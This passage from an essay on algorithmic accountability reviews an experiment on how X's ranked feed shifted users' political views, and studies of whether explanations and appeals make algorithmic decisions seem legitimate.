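A group of economists learned more about this from an experiment they ran without X's help in the summer of 2023, a few months after X published its code (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). They randomly assigned American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts the user followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

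About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Of those moved to the ranked feed, 25.2% came to think that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The users who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, and they gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They didn't become more attached to a party or more hostile to the other one.

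To find out why, the researchers asked some participants to install a program that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed was about 20% more likely to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It was 58% less likely to show a post from a news organisation and 27% more likely to show one from a political activist.

No one could have worked out these figures from the published code, because they depend on what people posted and how others responded. The figures don't show that anyone at X intended the result. A system that ranks posts higher when they get replies could favour conservative activists simply because more people reply to them.

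The experiment also casts doubt on one European remedy, the legal guarantee of an unprofiled feed. When the researchers moved people from the ranked feed to the chronological one, their opinions didn't change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they switch it off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent the summer on the ranked feed later had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. A user who chooses the unprofiled feed may therefore keep seeing posts from accounts that the ranked feed led her to follow.

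People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control, and this might explain why only they were affected. The group was also small, with about 1,200 people. The results apply to one platform in one country in 2023, and X could have changed its system during the study without telling anyone.

Still, residents of the unexplained city could use evidence of this kind. X let its users choose between two feeds, so the researchers could collect the evidence by comparing the ranked feed with the other one. The right to an unprofiled feed may prove more useful to researchers than to the people who use it. But measuring an effect doesn't correct it. X's American users can complain or leave, and European users have to wait for the Commission to act.

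### Explanations and trust

Many operators explain their systems in the hope of gaining people's trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether explanations do this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Participants read about an algorithm involved in either refusing a visa or identifying a possible case of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the person affected got an explanation. Explanations raised trust more than access did, though the effects weren't consistent across the two situations. Trust in the official who used the algorithm also rose somewhat.

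In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to rate the legitimacy of decisions made by companies' algorithms, based on short descriptions. Telling people that the company had given notice or published an impact statement generally didn't make a decision seem more legitimate. A good outcome did, and an appeals process helped when the outcome was bad. But most of these gains disappeared if the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary or offensive, such as the day of the week or someone's race.

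These experiments measure perceived legitimacy. The participants read invented cases, so they couldn't check whether an explanation was true or whether appeals ever succeeded. Suppose two transport offices both promise drivers an appeal. One cancels 30 of every 100 disputed charges, and the other rejects every appeal unread. Someone who knew only about the promise would rate them the same, but only the first gives drivers a real chance to contest a charge. A clear and polite letter about income averaging might have made Robodebt's recipients more trusting, but their debts would have been just as unlawful. Pamuk thinks it is dangerous to use transparency to build trust unless people can tell whether the trust is deserved.

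Martin and Waldman's participants weren't impressed by notices, but they cared about whether decisions could be appealed and whether the reasons for them were arbitrary. This is encouraging because their judgements followed at least some of the things that make power legitimate. But they knew about the arbitrary reasons only because the researchers had told them. A company that based decisions on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week, would probably leave that out of its explanation.
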